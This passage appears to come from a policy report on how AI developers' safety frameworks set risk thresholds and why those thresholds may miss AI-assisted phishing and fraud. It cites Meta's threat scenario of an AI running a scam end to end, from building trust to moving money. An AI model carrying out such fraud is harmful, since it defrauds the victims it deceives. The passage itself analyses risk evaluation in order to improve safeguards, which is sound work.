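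Most of these thresholds concern hacking. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its next models might reach its "high" level of cyber risk. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says new models could present a ‘high’ cyber risk* (2025) quoted OpenAI's examples, which were working exploits against well-defended systems and help with complex intrusions. A model could make phishing much cheaper without coming close to either capability.

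Meta's 2025 framework was the exception. One of the outcomes it listed was widespread economic damage from "scaled long form fraud and scams". In the threat scenario for that outcome, an AI runs a scam from start to finish, including building trust with the victim and moving the money, for much less than the same services cost on the black market.

Meta's description is closer to real harm than a hacking score, but it could still miss a serious increase in fraud. In the scam operation that Gressel and colleagues examined, 87% of the labour went into finding victims and building trust. An AI that took over all of that work would not meet Meta's description if people still laundered the money. For this outcome, Meta listed the capabilities of planning, using software and carrying out long tasks, but not persuasion, so a test based on that list might involve no people.

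Some companies deal with manipulation separately from cyber attacks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework, covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In April that year, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and left it to other policies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI counts harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and SaferAI intends its method to cover that risk.

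A manipulation threshold at least requires evidence about people, but it may fit phishing poorly. A fake invoice only has to look like the other invoices in the inbox. It doesn't have to change anyone's beliefs about an important subject, and the harm may come from sending a million such invoices.

Thresholds based on productivity would be easier to apply. In its first draft, in 2023, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled productivity on key cyber tasks, but later dropped this measure. In Braunschweig, small open models produced about four times as many clicks an hour as a skilled writer. If phishing had counted as a key task, those models and many others would have been rated high-risk, so the measure might have done little to help decide which new models need extra safeguards.

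An alternative is to set the threshold by harm. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, provides a baseline and gives a 10% increase as one possible threshold. In the worked example, personalisation increases compromised accounts by 76%, far above that threshold. But a company that waited for a 10% increase in losses in the FBI's figures might not be able to tell it from normal yearly variation.

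The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to work out which steps hold attackers back and where AI could remove those obstacles. Writing a fluent email probably no longer holds phishers back. The remaining obstacles include finding accurate information about the recipient, getting past login and payment checks, and keeping enough conversations going. A framework could set a separate threshold for each obstacle and use field tests on people wherever a step depends on what the recipient does.
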